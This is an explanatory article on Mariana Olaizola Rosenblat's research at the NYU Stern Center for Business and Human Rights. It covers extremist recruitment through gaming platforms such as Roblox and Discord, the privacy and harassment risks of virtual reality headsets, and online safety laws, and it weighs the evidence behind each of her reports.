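# Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat's technology policy research at the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights

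## Who is Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, and what does her Center do?

Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat is a lawyer who studies how technology companies and the governments that regulate them should protect people online. Since August 2022 she has advised the Center for Business and Human Rights at New York University's Stern School of Business on technology and law. Her main reports there cover extremists' use of gaming platforms, the risks of virtual reality and related devices, and online safety laws around the world.

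She has a degree in political theory from Princeton and a law degree from Yale. She then became a Lecturer-in-Law at the University of Chicago, where she helped teach the Global Human Rights Clinic, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' profile of her. She has also consulted for the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) in Argentina and Geneva, the Council of Europe's human rights office, and the Center for Diversity and National Harmony in Myanmar. That background shapes the reports, in which she works out which rights each technology puts at risk and whether companies or governments have the duty to act.

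The Center's *About* page still lists her on its team, and the policy sites Lawfare and Tech Policy Press both call her a policy advisor on technology and law. Her Live Science profile lists her fields as online gaming, social media, encrypted messaging and immersive technology (devices and software that place digital content around the user in three dimensions).

### The reports and their credits

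- May 2023: Olaizola Rosenblat (2023), in *Gaming The System*, examined how extremists exploit online games and the platforms around them. The title page names her as sole author and credits Paul M. Barrett, the Center's deputy director, with help on conception and editing.
- September 2023: Olaizola Rosenblat (2023), in *Reality Check*, turned to privacy and safety in immersive technology. She is again sole author, and Barrett has the same credit.
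- April 2025: Olaizola Rosenblat, Agrawal and Yap (2025), in *Online Safety Regulations Around The World*, compared laws that require online services to prevent or address harm to users. Ayushi Agrawal and Isaac Yap, then master's students at NYU School of Law, provided research and analysis, and Barrett helped with the editing.

Some catalogues credit the gaming report differently. VOX-Pol, a European research network on online extremism, lists it under Rosenblat and Barrett, and MediaWell, a Social Science Research Council site, gives the byline as "Mariana Rosenblat and Paul Barrett." The title page is the better authority, though Barrett's credit for "conception" suggests that he helped choose the report's subject.

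The Center has also worked on generative AI, software that produces text or images on request. Her Center profile lists no report on that subject. The profile is out of date, since it omits the 2025 guide, but it gives no reason to credit her with the Center's AI reports.

### A human rights center in a business school

Michael Posner founded the Center in 2013 with Sarah Labowitz, a former colleague at the US State Department. Posner had been assistant secretary of state for democracy, human rights and labor under President Obama, and before that he had led the advocacy group Human Rights First for almost three decades. The Center was the first human rights center at a business school. Posner wanted it there because companies felt at ease in business schools. He told a friend that he wanted to go to "the home court", according to a Poets&Quants for Undergrads profile of the Center.

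Weeks after he arrived, the Rana Plaza factory complex in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,100 garment workers. *A Decade of Leading the Way on Business and Human Rights*, the Center's ten-year brochure, describes its response as the model for its later work. Western clothing brands did not own the factories and tended to deflect responsibility for them. The Center's researchers asked how so many brands' labels had ended up in the rubble and identified subcontracting as a common and risky practice. A follow-up study documented more than 7,000 garment factories in Bangladesh, far more than the industry had estimated, and found that many were outside the new safety schemes. The Center addressed its recommendations to the brands and factory owners whose purchasing and production arrangements had created the risk.

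The Center calls this approach "pro-business, high standards". The Center accepts that companies should make money, and looks for the point in their ordinary operations where harm arises. It also wants standards for whole industries. On its page about the Center, NYU Stern says it is not enough for each company to be on its own human rights "journey", because without shared standards nobody can measure what a company has done. Olaizola Rosenblat applied this idea to games. Extremists move to whichever site tolerates them, so one strict company mostly pushes the problem elsewhere. She therefore asked game companies to agree on common rules and submit to outside review.

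The Center works from the premise that sector-wide human rights standards make companies more profitable in the long term. Olaizola Rosenblat's own material does not always support this premise. At DLive, a live-streaming site, a former employee warned a co-founder about white supremacist streamers, and the co-founder reportedly answered that the company wanted to keep them because "they brought in numbers". When profit and safety conflict like this, appealing to a company's long-term self-interest may not be enough.

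The Center came to a similar view of social media. It has published more than a dozen reports on the industry since 2017. At first it mainly urged companies to regulate themselves, and it added proposals for government intervention when it judged that they weren't. Her reports show a similar shift. In 2023 she addressed all five recommendations of the gaming report to companies and suggested that the industry could pre-empt regulation by voluntarily sharing data with researchers. *Reality Check*, published four months later, has six recommendations for companies and three for the US government. All eight in the 2025 guide are for regulators, though part of that shift is due to the subject, since recommendations in a guide to laws are naturally meant for the people who write them.

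### What human rights standards ask of companies

Human rights treaties bind states. The most important one for online speech is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects freedom of expression in Article 19 and privacy in Article 17. Under the Covenant, a government's restriction on speech must pass three tests, which Olaizola Rosenblat and colleagues set out in the 2025 guide. The law must state the restriction clearly enough for people and platforms to know what it prohibits (the legality principle). The restriction must serve a legitimate aim, such as public order or the rights of others. It must also be necessary and proportionate to that aim, so blocking a whole website to suppress a few posts will usually fail.

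Companies have not signed the Covenant. A softer norm applies to them, the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, a company has a responsibility to respect human rights, which means finding out where its business may harm people, preventing or reducing that harm, and helping to put it right when it happens. A clothing brand, for example, should know its suppliers, and a gaming platform should ask, before switching on voice chat between strangers, who might abuse it and how the company would know.

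In the gaming report, Olaizola Rosenblat urges companies to ban hate-based harassment and incitement and to act on them at once. In the 2025 guide, she and her co-authors warn governments against ordering platforms to remove content that is harmful but legal, unless the law defines it precisely. These positions are consistent because a private company that bans a racist slogan is setting the terms of its own service, while a government that orders the ban is limiting speech, which the First Amendment would forbid in most cases in the United States. The distinction is less clear when a company removes speech because it fears a fine, and much of the argument over online safety laws concerns that situation.

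### Who pays for the work

The Center put its annual budget at $3 million in the brochure and said its 2023 funding came from individuals (50%), foundations (30%), NYU Stern (15%) and corporations (5%). If those shares apply to the whole budget, corporations give about $150,000 a year. NYU Stern names only the school, foundations and individual donors as funders on its page about the Center.

All three reports acknowledge the Open Society Foundations, the grant-making network that George Soros founded, for supporting the Center's work on technology and democracy. *Reality Check* also acknowledges Craig Newmark Philanthropies. Newmark, who founded the classified-advertising site craigslist, also sits on the Center's advisory council, which, according to NYU Stern, gives the Center strategic guidance.

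The Center campaigns as well as doing research. It briefs congressional staff, gives its views to regulators and in 2023 filed a brief with the US Supreme Court in a case about platforms' liability for terrorist propaganda. Large social media companies have sometimes asked it for advice privately. The Center's foundation funding probably influences which questions it takes up more than what it finds, since foundations tend to support groups whose aims they share. The acknowledgments don't list amounts or describe any role for the funders in the research. Readers can check some of the evidence themselves, since the laws are public and Olaizola Rosenblat offers the anonymised data from her gaming survey on request.

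### How she works and where she publishes

The gaming report has the widest mix of methods. She reviewed existing research, interviewed gamers, company executives and experts, and took her own screenshots of user names and profiles on Call of Duty and Steam in November 2022. The Center also commissioned a survey from the games analysts Newzoo and the data-collection company Dynata. The survey ran from January 19 to 23, 2023, and 1,128 players of online multiplayer games completed it, with 220 to 237 in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and South Korea. She asked players because most game companies do not let researchers see what people say in their games, so outsiders cannot count extremist remarks directly. The survey relies on what players remember encountering.

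Immersive devices had not reached a mass market in 2023, so for *Reality Check* she had to anticipate harms that wider use could bring. She based her analysis on what the hardware can record and on early reports of abuse.

The 2025 guide compares legal texts. It covers 26 regulations in 19 jurisdictions, eight of which are US states, and sorts their requirements into four kinds: content, product design, disclosure and procedure. It includes only laws from constitutional democracies, on the assumption that authoritarian governments offer poor models. That filter is sensible for a guide that recommends practices, but it excludes China, which has one of the largest systems of internet control in the world. The guide calls the study "intentionally selective", while Just Security's *Online Safety Regulations Around the World*, a companion article by a member of the Center's staff, refers to a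 "systematic review", which suggests broader coverage.

Just Security, a law and policy forum, lists her as a guest author. She also has author pages at Lawfare, which covers law and national security, at Tech Policy Press, and at the popular science site Live Science. These outlets bring her work to lawyers, officials and general readers. Just Security and Tech Policy Press have ties to her employer, as they and the Center jointly organised the symposium in which the companion article appeared.

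### Content moderation and the businesses behind it

Content moderation is a platform's work of finding and acting on posts, speech or behaviour that break its rules, which companies publish as community guidelines or codes of conduct. Moderation is reactive when the company responds to a user's report or an authority's removal order, and proactive when the company looks for violations itself. The company must then decide what to do, from deleting a message to suspending an account or permanently banning the user. Banned users can often come back under a new name, so a platform also needs a way to recognise them.

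Both methods have gaps. Reactive moderation relies on user reports, but in the gaming survey only 38% of those who had suffered severe harassment had reported it to the game's publisher or developer. Proactive moderation depends on what software can recognise. Text filters block slurs, but users evade them with deliberate misspellings. Another tool is good at catching copies of known extremist material by comparing uploads with a database of hashes, or digital fingerprints, but it is of little use against new material. Roblox, a platform on which users build their own games, and Epic Games, the publisher of Fortnite, told Olaizola Rosenblat that software and then a person check every item a user creates before others can see it.

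No such check is possible for live speech. Twitch, the live-streaming site, carried two and a half million hours of new video a day when its staff spoke to her. Voice chat in a game disappears as soon as the players stop talking, unless the company records it. In 2022 Riot Games and Activision Blizzard announced that they would start recording voice chat in some titles, though only to investigate complaints afterwards. Closer monitoring would catch more abuse, but it would also reduce users' privacy and lead to more speech being wrongly deleted.

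How a platform makes money affects which of these problems it has. The table shows how her two 2023 reports describe five services. Twitch, Discord and Steam are what she calls gaming-adjacent platforms, which gamers use heavily but which are not games.

| Service | Main source of income | How users communicate |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Advertising targeted with user data | Largely public posts, which software ranks |
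| Twitch | Advertising, which it shares with streamers | Mostly public live video with text chat |
| Discord | Premium subscriptions and paid upgrades | Mostly private groups ("servers"), by text, voice and video |
| Steam | Commission of 20% to 30% on game sales | Discussion boards, community pages and voice chat |
| Roblox | A cut of creators' profits and other transactions | Shared virtual worlds that users build |

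Facebook profits from attention, so critics concentrate on its recommender system, the software that selects and ranks what each user sees. Gaming spaces generally have no such system. A law that makes companies explain their rankings would affect Facebook's feed but change little in a private Discord server, where volunteers chosen from the users do much or all of the moderating. Game companies have a commercial reason to add chat, because players who can talk to one another stay loyal to a game and spend more on it. Many companies added live voice chat before they had the staff or technology to moderate it.

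## What did her gaming report find, and how strong is its evidence?

In *Gaming The System*, Olaizola Rosenblat argues that extremists took advantage of chat features that game companies were not ready to moderate. She is concerned about the social side of gaming, where strangers talk under assumed names and can then move into private groups that outsiders can't see. She does not claim that violent games make people violent, an effect that researchers looked for after the school shootings of the 1990s without finding conclusive evidence.

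Vice (2023) reported her position accurately, but Sereni overstated it in *Cater to the Audience* by quoting her under a heading stating that white supremacist messaging in online gaming "causes" radicalization.

She uses the researcher J. M. Berger's definition of extremism as a belief system held together by unwavering hostility towards an out-group. Companies can't police beliefs, so she asks them to ban behaviour, namely incitement and hate-based harassment (abuse of a player over their real or perceived identity).

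### Six ways extremists use games

Olaizola Rosenblat lists six strategies:

- Extremists make their own games. In 2002 the National Alliance, a US white supremacist group, produced *Ethnic Cleansing*, in which the player shoots Black, Latino and Jewish characters.
- They modify existing games. Islamic State altered the military shooter *ARMA III* so that its own fighters became the heroes.
- They use chat inside games to find sympathisers and possible recruits.
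- They gather people on gaming-adjacent platforms such as Discord, where they draw them into more radical ideas and sometimes into action.
- They borrow the look of games for propaganda. A 2014 Islamic State film imitated *Call of Duty* and *Grand Theft Auto*.
- They treat real violence as a game. During the livestream of the 2019 synagogue shooting in Poway, California, one viewer wrote "get the high score", possibly without realising that the attack was real.

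She spends most of the report on chat in games and on the platforms around them. Most gamers dismiss games like *Ethnic Cleansing* as crude and badly made. Private chat is much harder for outsiders to notice, and the large mainstream companies that run it could intervene.

### From a Roblox game to a Discord server

Her most detailed evidence of recruitment comes from German state police files that the extremism researcher Daniel Koehler and colleagues had examined. One file concerns a boy they call "A". *Virtual Worlds, Real Threats* (Hamming, 2025), an article on extremists' use of Roblox, gives his age as 12.

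"A" was playing a strategy game set in the Second World War on Roblox when he made friends with a 16-year-old. After they had met several more times in the game, the older boy invited him to a Discord server called "NSDAP", the German abbreviation for the Nazi party, with a swastika as its logo. Nobody on the server discussed games. "A" joined as a "recruit", the lowest rank in a hierarchy with groups named after the SS and the SA, two Nazi paramilitary organisations. To rise in rank and see more exclusive material, members had to swear an oath to Hitler. The older boy talked to him regularly about far-right politics and told him to prove his loyalty by shouting "Heil Hitler" at school or at home, which he did.

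A second boy, "B", followed a similar route from Roblox to several far-right Discord servers. His contacts there sent him propaganda and pointed him to websites on building weapons. He received direct instructions to carry out an attack and write a manifesto, which an informant passed to the police.

These files are good evidence that the route exists, since investigators reconstructed it from records. They can't show how common it is, because police open a file only after something has gone badly wrong. They also show why one company may miss the danger. On Roblox, "A" had mostly made a friend who liked the same game, and the indoctrination took place on another company's service.

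Joining "A" required a personal invitation, but anyone could find similar servers through Disboard, a listing site that volunteers run independently of Discord. Discord's own search showed respectable-looking servers. On Disboard, server owners could post advertisements with searchable tags and a button that took visitors to Discord. In November 2022 Olaizola Rosenblat searched Disboard for "far-right". A server near the top of the results was tagged "88", a code for "Heil Hitler". It offered a library of Nazi propaganda and sessions for "raiding/doxxing", which means swamping people with abuse and publishing their private details.

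The advertisement called this a "gateway server" to a larger, hidden one. Julia Ebner, who spent two years undercover in extremist networks, told Olaizola Rosenblat that administrators use an open server as an "arrival hall", where they question newcomers about their ideology and may demand a time-stamped photograph of their skin to exclude racial minorities. Discord knew about Disboard and supplied it with data through an API, which lets one company's software draw on another's. Discord declined to comment on this.

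The screenshot shows that the gateway server had eight members, six of them online, while the advertisement claimed 150 on the messaging app Telegram. Her search shows that openly Nazi servers were easy to find and that Discord had failed to remove them, but it is weak evidence of how many people joined.

### What 1,128 players reported

The survey of 1,128 multiplayer gamers, conducted in January 2023, was meant to gauge the scale of extremism and harassment. It found that 51% had come across an extremist statement or narrative while playing in the previous year, and 36% had suffered severe harassment. Severe harassment covered stalking, hate-raiding (a coordinated mass attack on one player), sexual harassment, threats of violence, doxing and swatting (a hoax call that sends armed police to someone's home).

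The margin of error for a survey percentage is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of people who answered. For 51% of 1,128 people, the margin is 2.9 points, so the true figure is probably between 48% and 54%. The 38% reporting rate among harassed players is based on only about 400 people and has a margin of about five points. For a single country, the margin is six to seven points, as the table shows for severe harassment.

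| Country | Respondents | Severely harassed in the past year | Range allowing for sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 237 | 42% | 36–48% |
| South Korea | 220 | 42% | 35–49% |
| United Kingdom | 221 | 38% | 32–44% |
| France | 228 | 33% | 27–39% |
| Germany | 222 | 32% | 26–38% |

Most of these ranges overlap heavily, so the survey can't rank the five countries. The country figures average about 37%, one percentage point above the published total, which is a negligible difference. The evidence for a difference between age groups is stronger. Benzinga's *Survey reveals over half of game users encounter extremist ideologies* reports that 24% of under-18s had experienced hate-raiding, while Olaizola Rosenblat's charts show 15% for adults.

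The formula assumes a random sample. Newzoo and Dynata sought a nationally representative panel, but people who sign up to answer surveys may differ from other gamers in ways that no formula accounts for. Players' memories and judgment also vary, so some would have counted a tasteless joke and others would have missed a code like "88".

A bigger problem is that the 51% covers such a wide range of experiences. Players counted if they had encountered statements that one ethnic, gender or religious group is inferior, or that violence against a group is justified. The most common of the five specific ideas in the charts by age was that women are inferior, which 18% of one age group and 21% of the other had encountered. The figures for the idea that the white race is superior were 13% and 16%. The 51% therefore counts a sexist insult from a player who lost a game in the same way as a neo-Nazi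 promoting his views to a child. Only the second is close to what most people would understand by extremists exploiting games.

The narrower figures fit reasonably well with other surveys. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, polls American gamers every year. In its 2022 survey, which Olaizola Rosenblat cites, one in five adult players had come across white supremacist statements in games. ADL's *Hate Is No Game* (2022) put the 2021 figure for players aged 13 to 17 at nearly one in ten.

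Video Games Europe, an industry trade body, commissioned the research firm Jigsaw to survey 2,500 teenagers aged 12 to 15 and 2,500 adults in five European countries. Only 12% of the teenagers and 3% of the adults named video games as a source of recent online harm, while 70% and 63% named social media. Video Games Europe also cites child-safety helplines, which traced 8% of the problems they logged in early 2025 to gaming platforms and 68% to social media. These figures are compatible with hers, because she surveyed only people who play with others online and asked what they had come across, while Jigsaw asked a wider group where they had been harmed. The industry's figures suggest that games are a smaller source of trouble than social media for most teenagers.

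### Does exposure lead to recruitment?

None of these surveys measured recruitment. Christopher Ferguson, a professor at Stetson University, told *Wired* that there was "no evidence" of large-scale or systematic use of video games to recruit extremists. Olaizola Rosenblat quotes him and replies that critics can say this only because companies withhold the data that would test it. Of the major game companies, only Roblox and Steam let outsiders draw some data from their systems, and Roblox's data excluded chat logs.

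Her complaint about the data is fair, but missing data doesn't support either side. A pilot study by the United Nations Office of Counter-Terrorism (2022), published seven months before her report, was more cautious. It called the existing evidence "largely anecdotal" and too thin to judge the extent or severity of the problem. Her survey provided better evidence about exposure, but not about recruitment.

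The closest measure of persuasion in her report comes from the ADL's 2021 survey. Among players who had encountered extremist ideas in games, 8% said they wanted to find out more, another 8% passed the ideas to someone who might agree, and 3% joined in. She writes that these percentages represent "millions of Americans". About 97 million Americans played online multiplayer games, and if one in five of them encountered such ideas, 8% would be about 1.6 million people and 3% about 600,000. The total reaches "millions" only if the groups are added together. Wanting to find out more is also very different from joining a movement, and some of those players may simply have been alarmed.

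Solid evidence supports her claims that extremists use these platforms and that a few children have been recruited through them. In her conclusion, she also states that people "radicalized in gaming sites" committed the 2022 mass shootings in Buffalo, New York, and Highland Park, Illinois. The Buffalo gunman kept a diary on Discord in which he traced his racism to an online game, and he also used Discord to plan the attack. The Highland Park gunman ran his own Discord server. These facts show where the two men spent time and how the Buffalo gunman explained himself, but they don't establish that gaming sites turned either man into a killer.

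Hamming, who runs a consultancy on extremism and platform safety, calls the later Roblox cases "low-prevalence but high-impact", which is probably the best short description of the problem. Even a rare route into terrorism can justify expensive precautions, but the argument for them has to rest on how bad the outcome would be, since nobody has shown that such cases are common.

With full chat logs, researchers could settle part of the dispute by counting how often adults with extremist accounts approach younger players and invite them to other platforms. They would still need to follow those players onto Discord or Telegram to learn who was persuaded.

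### What the companies said

A Roblox spokesperson cited the company's thousands of moderators and told Olaizola Rosenblat that "extremist content is extremely rare on our platform" and that most users were very unlikely to see it. Axios' *Experts warn about rising extremism in gaming* (2022) had quoted the same sentence from Roblox a year earlier. Between the two statements, a 10-year-old Jewish girl walked into a recreation of the Third Reich that stayed up on Roblox for more than 30 minutes. The claim may still be true, given the size of the platform, but outsiders could not check it.

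Twitch's representatives gave more detail, saying that violent hate speech had fallen by 85% since a peak in 2021, and that staff reviewed 80% of user reports within ten minutes and reports of terrorism or hateful conduct within five. That is fast, but still too slow for a live attack. The Buffalo gunman streamed on Twitch for nearly two minutes before the company cut him off, long enough for viewers to copy the footage and spread it.

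Discord said that hate had no place on its service and that a dedicated team looked for violent groups. In early 2022 it acted on 74% of user reports of violent extremism but only 9% of those about harassment or bullying. Olaizola Rosenblat points out that Discord did not say how long it took to act or how many people saw the material before it did. Those would be better measures, since a server does more harm the longer it recruits. Steam and Activision Blizzard, the publisher of *Call of Duty*, did not respond to her.

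### Five recommendations and what came of them

Olaizola Rosenblat asked companies to write clear rules, enforce them better, build in safety from the start, share data with independent researchers, and agree on industry-wide standards. By 2026 companies had made the most progress on the measures they could take alone and without outside scrutiny.

Game companies' rules were weak when she wrote her report. In a study of 60 popular multiplayer games, researchers at the University of California, Irvine found that more than half had no separate code of conduct on their websites. Among the game companies she examined, only Roblox had a sufficiently clear policy against extremism. Roblox's rules now also cover what users do on other platforms, which Hamming says is unusual in the industry. Twitch adopted a similar policy in 2021, so the idea predates her report.

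ADL's *Hate is No Game*, the 2023 edition of its survey, noted growing efforts to tackle abuse in voice chat. It also estimated that 83 million of the 110 million online multiplayer gamers in the United States had been exposed to hate and harassment in the previous six months. In 2025, Roblox introduced Sentinel, an AI system that looks for early signs of child endangerment. Hamming puts Roblox's traffic at 6.1 billion chat messages a day.

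According to the criminal complaint in a January 2025 case, James Wesley Burger, a Texan, used Roblox's chat to discuss attacking a Christian music festival and wrote "martyrdom or bust". Another user reported him to the FBI. Roblox then responded quickly, and its connection and billing records helped investigators confirm his identity. But the company's help came after a user had raised the alarm, and Olaizola Rosenblat had criticised this reliance on user reports.

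Progress has been clearest on safety by design, which means building in protections before release. She had argued that technology open to abuse should not develop faster than the technology needed to control it, and hoped that games would set an example for virtual reality. In late 2024 Roblox restricted direct messages for children under 13, sorted its games into four levels of maturity and let parents manage their children's settings remotely. These limits might have slowed the recruitment of "A" had they existed when he was playing, though recruiters can also invite players by voice or within a game. Roblox added them 18 years after its launch, so they were not part of its original design.

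Companies have done the least about access to data. In September 2025 Olaizola Rosenblat told Axios that "most researchers are basically blind" to what happens in private gaming chats (*Rise of the new radical internet*, 2025). She said companies could look inside these chats, but that finding dangerous conversations was like searching for a drop in the ocean and most companies had invested too little in trying. Roblox now publishes a yearly transparency report, but the EU's Digital Services Act requires it, whereas she had proposed voluntary sharing.

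There is also little sign of the common standards she wanted. She proposed building them on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body through which technology companies share tools and knowledge. Only four of its 22 members in 2023 were gaming or gaming-adjacent companies. By September 2025 it had more than 30 members and its experts were studying extremism in games. This falls short of her proposal for detailed rules and regular independent checks on whether companies follow them.

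It is hard to say how much her report contributed to any of this, because companies were also under pressure from lawsuits and Congress. By September 2025, Louisiana and an Iowa family had sued Roblox for allegedly failing to protect children. A man the family's 13-year-old daughter had met on the platform had kidnapped and raped her. Roblox declined to discuss the claims but told Axios it held itself to the highest safety standards. After the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk that month, the chair of the House Oversight Committee asked the heads of Discord, Steam, Twitch and Reddit to testify about the radicalization of their users. The ADL had meanwhile interviewed Olaizola Rosenblat for its podcast, in ADL's *Create Just Worlds*, and called her report a "watershed".

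### From companies to regulators

In September 2024 the Center launched the Working Group on Gaming and Regulation, of which Olaizola Rosenblat is a member. The group meets weekly, writes to governments and tries to reach consensus. Its members include academics, officials from the Irish and German regulators, and employees of Microsoft, Epic Games and Modulate, a company that sells software for moderating voice chat. This mix gives the group practical knowledge that outside researchers lack, but it also means that companies help draft proposals for their own regulation and that the group may never put forward a proposal the companies strongly dislike.

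The group took up the data problem first, in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Feedback to the European Commission on Its Draft Delegated Regulation* (2024). The paper separates data that platforms keep, such as account details and user-built worlds, from data that soon vanishes, such as live speech and play. Researchers could study the first kind in bulk through an API. The second kind matters more for understanding recruitment, but companies would have to pay to store it, and storing it would put players' privacy at risk. Olaizola Rosenblat had written in her 2023 report that anonymising data would protect users' privacy, but the later paper gives more weight to the cost and difficulty.

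In its *Feedback on the European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Protection of Minors* (June 2025), the Working Group on Gaming and Regulation wrote that no foolproof method of age assurance exists for games, so platforms may protect children best by making the service safer for everybody. The group also asked for real-time moderation and for independent experts to check companies' judgments about their own risks. Modulate's representative co-wrote the feedback, and the company stands to gain if regulators demand more live moderation. The recommendation for real-time moderation still follows from the evidence, because a report filed after a match comes too late to stop a threat or an invitation.

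The Working Group on Gaming and Regulation then wrote in *Feedback to EU Commission Digital Fairness Act* (2025) that free-to-play games depend on advertising and in-game purchases, which gives companies strong incentives to use manipulative design. Writing for the group in *Feedback on the EU's Consumer Agenda 2025–2030*, Sas (2025) urged the EU to clarify and enforce its existing rules on such practices before adding more.

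Extremism is a small part of the Working Group on Gaming and Regulation's *Submission to the mission on the potential risks of video games* (April 2026), which is addressed to a French government inquiry. The submission divides the risks to children into content, contact with other players, privacy, spending and compulsive play. It cites *Gaming The System* among its sources on contact, and says that games with open chat and weak parental controls "may" become breeding grounds for extremist recruitment. That wording fits the evidence better than the stronger claims in the 2023 report's conclusion.

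The group advised France to regulate risky features rather than games as a whole. A game without chat would not be subject to rules about strangers talking to children, but a game with gambling-like "loot boxes", which sell random prizes, would be subject to rules on spending. This approach is harder to apply to Roblox or Fortnite, because each platform may host hundreds of thousands of user-made games and many of the creators are minors. Fortnite bans its creators from using casino-style games of chance, and Roblox requires its creators to publish the odds of winning random items. The group doubts that such rules can keep up with the number of new games.

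## What risks does she see in immersive technology, encrypted messaging and generative AI?

In *Reality Check*, Olaizola Rosenblat warns of two main risks from immersive technology. Companies could learn things that users never chose to reveal, and people could attack one another in virtual spaces in ways that feel physical. The technology ranges from virtual reality (VR) headsets, which replace what the wearer sees, to augmented reality glasses, which lay digital images over the wearer's surroundings. A year later she co-wrote a report on political propaganda in encrypted messaging apps, whose privacy protects users but also makes abuse harder to stop.

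### What a headset records

A headset has to measure its wearer's body to work. Sensors track the head continuously so that the picture moves with it, since the wearer may otherwise feel sick. Outward-facing cameras map the room so that people don't walk into furniture. Inward-facing cameras follow the eyes so that the wearer can select things by looking at them and an avatar, the figure that represents a user, can make eye contact. More advanced devices can also record facial expressions, pupil size or heart rate.

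The privacy problem begins when a company keeps and analyses this data. In 2023 scientists at the University of California, Berkeley and the company Unanimous AI studied 55,000 players of *Beat Saber*, a VR game. Their software picked out the right player 94% of the time from 100 seconds of basic movement. They could also infer more than 40 attributes of each player, including some mental and physical conditions.

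That is striking, since a random guess would be right once in 55,000 attempts. But the software was matching players whose movements it already had on file, so a company could not use it to name a complete stranger. It could recognise someone who came back under a new account, which would help a platform keep out banned users but make it very hard for anyone else to stay anonymous.

Eye movements, pupil size and heart rate could reveal more than what people type into a search engine, because they show how a person reacts, often involuntarily. A company could use these reactions to profile what someone likes, fears or finds attractive, a practice researchers call "biometric psychography". Louis Rosenberg, the founder of Unanimous AI, describes how a company might then use the profile to change something in the virtual world, measure the user's reaction and adjust the next attempt until the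 user bought the product or believed the message.

Olaizola Rosenblat finds Rosenberg's case compelling. However, the evidence for manipulation is much weaker than the evidence for identification, because Rosenberg describes what a company could build and the *Beat Saber* study tested only whether people can be identified by their movements. Olaizola Rosenblat is also concerned about people who never chose to use the technology. Augmented reality glasses are meant to be worn for long periods in public, where their cameras could record the faces and walking styles of passers-by.

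### Why consent may not protect users

Privacy laws in most US states protect information that identifies somebody, and a few protect biometric data such as fingerprints. A company could build a profile of a user's fears from eye movements without using data these laws cover. California's law does cover psychological profiles and lets residents stop a company from selling or sharing them, but the company that collected the data can still use it.

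The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is broader, covering any personal data that a company uses to learn about someone or make decisions about them. It also bans the processing of some sensitive data without explicit consent. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that nearly all these protections disappear once a user agrees to the terms, which most people do because they otherwise can't use the product. She overstates this for Europe, where a company must still limit what it collects and keep to its stated purpose after a user consents. Her criticism of consent itself is stronger, because someone who agrees to eye tracking so that an avatar looks more natural cannot know what the company may later infer from the recordings.

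As of 2023, Apple had promised not to collect eye-movement data but had not said what it would do with data on body movement and faces. Meta reserved wide freedom to use tracking data once users had switched the tracking features on. It stressed that it shared only "abstracted" data, not raw recordings, with outside developers. A former employee of its VR division told Olaizola Rosenblat that even abstracted data shows where a person's attention is going.

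She asked companies to erase bodily data, and anything derived from it, as soon as the device no longer needed it. She also asked them to audit the developers who receive their data and to stop building psychological profiles. Deletion is probably the most useful of these proposals, because a company that keeps no record of how people move can't match a player to past movements or build a profile from them. Outsiders would still need some way to check that the company had deleted the data.

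She also asked Congress for a federal privacy law that would restrict this kind of profiling. Under her proposal, a company could not withhold a whole product from people who refused one use of their data. She suggested building on the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which a House committee approved in July 2022 but which had already lapsed when the Congress ended in January 2023. She wanted Congress either to strengthen the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, or to create a new agency for digital industries. She also called for public research on the technology's effects on health and the environment.

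### When someone attacks an avatar

Mel Slater, a professor at the University of Barcelona, found that people in VR often respond to events as if they were real, even when they know they are not. He gives the example of a person who tries to sit on a virtual chair and falls to the floor. Exposure therapy for phobias works in VR because people respond this way. Slater also found that people readily treat a virtual body as their own.

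An assault on an avatar can feel like an assault on the user. Chanelle Siggens said that when she asked a male avatar to stop groping her in a VR game, he shrugged as if he could do what he wanted. Michelle Cortese, a VR designer who worked at Meta, panicked when a computer-controlled character loomed over and pushed at her, even though she was standing among friends in real life.

Slater's work is good evidence of the immediate reaction. Olaizola Rosenblat goes further and writes that such experiences can cause "deep and lasting psychological harm". That is plausible, especially for people who have survived a real assault, as Cortese pointed out. But Olaizola Rosenblat also writes that the long-term health effects of immersion are unknown, and asks the government to fund studies that follow users over time.

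Gestures in VR vanish as quickly as voice chat and are harder for software to judge than words. The same arm movement may be a wave or a grope, depending on where the other avatar is standing. 3D classifiers, programs that recognise abuse in three dimensions, need large sets of labelled examples to learn from. Brittan Heller, an expert on law and immersive technology, says the lack of such sets severely limits what platforms can detect.

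In 2022 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent researchers into VRChat, a social app that Meta's headset store listed as suitable for children aged 13 and over. They said they encountered abusive behaviour every seven minutes. In one case a man kept shouting sexual comments at a group of girls after they told him they were minors. The figure measures how often the researchers encountered abuse, not the share of users who suffered it.

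In February 2022, after users complained of harassment in Horizon Worlds, Meta's own virtual world, the company added a "personal boundary" that keeps other avatars at a distance. Meta was less strict about apps from other companies, and in May 2023 it told their developers to handle users' reports themselves. When a parent wrote on Meta's forum that other players had violently threatened their son in the game *Gorilla Tag*, a Meta employee told parents to contact the developers. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, wanted "almost Disney levels of safety" in Meta's own worlds, but he told staff that policing users' speech and behaviour on a large scale was practically impossible.

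### Safety and privacy pull against each other

Olaizola Rosenblat wants platforms to detect abuse automatically as it happens. Training the software requires collecting and keeping recordings of how people move, but she also wants companies to erase bodily data quickly. She suggests that companies could estimate users' ages from data that headsets already collect, although elsewhere she worries about this kind of inference from the body.

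She would settle such conflicts by having companies apply the three human rights tests for limits on speech to their own monitoring. Where the tests call for a clear law, companies would instead give users clear notice. The tests are useful, but two companies could apply them in good faith and reach different answers.

Meta's system for reporting abuse in Horizon Worlds is a reasonable compromise. The headset records the user's most recent interactions and deletes them unless the user sends them to Meta with a complaint. Companies could also train detection software on recordings of paid volunteers and run it on the headset itself. This would meet most of her privacy demands, though it would cost more than training the software on customers' data.

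### The mass market that did not arrive

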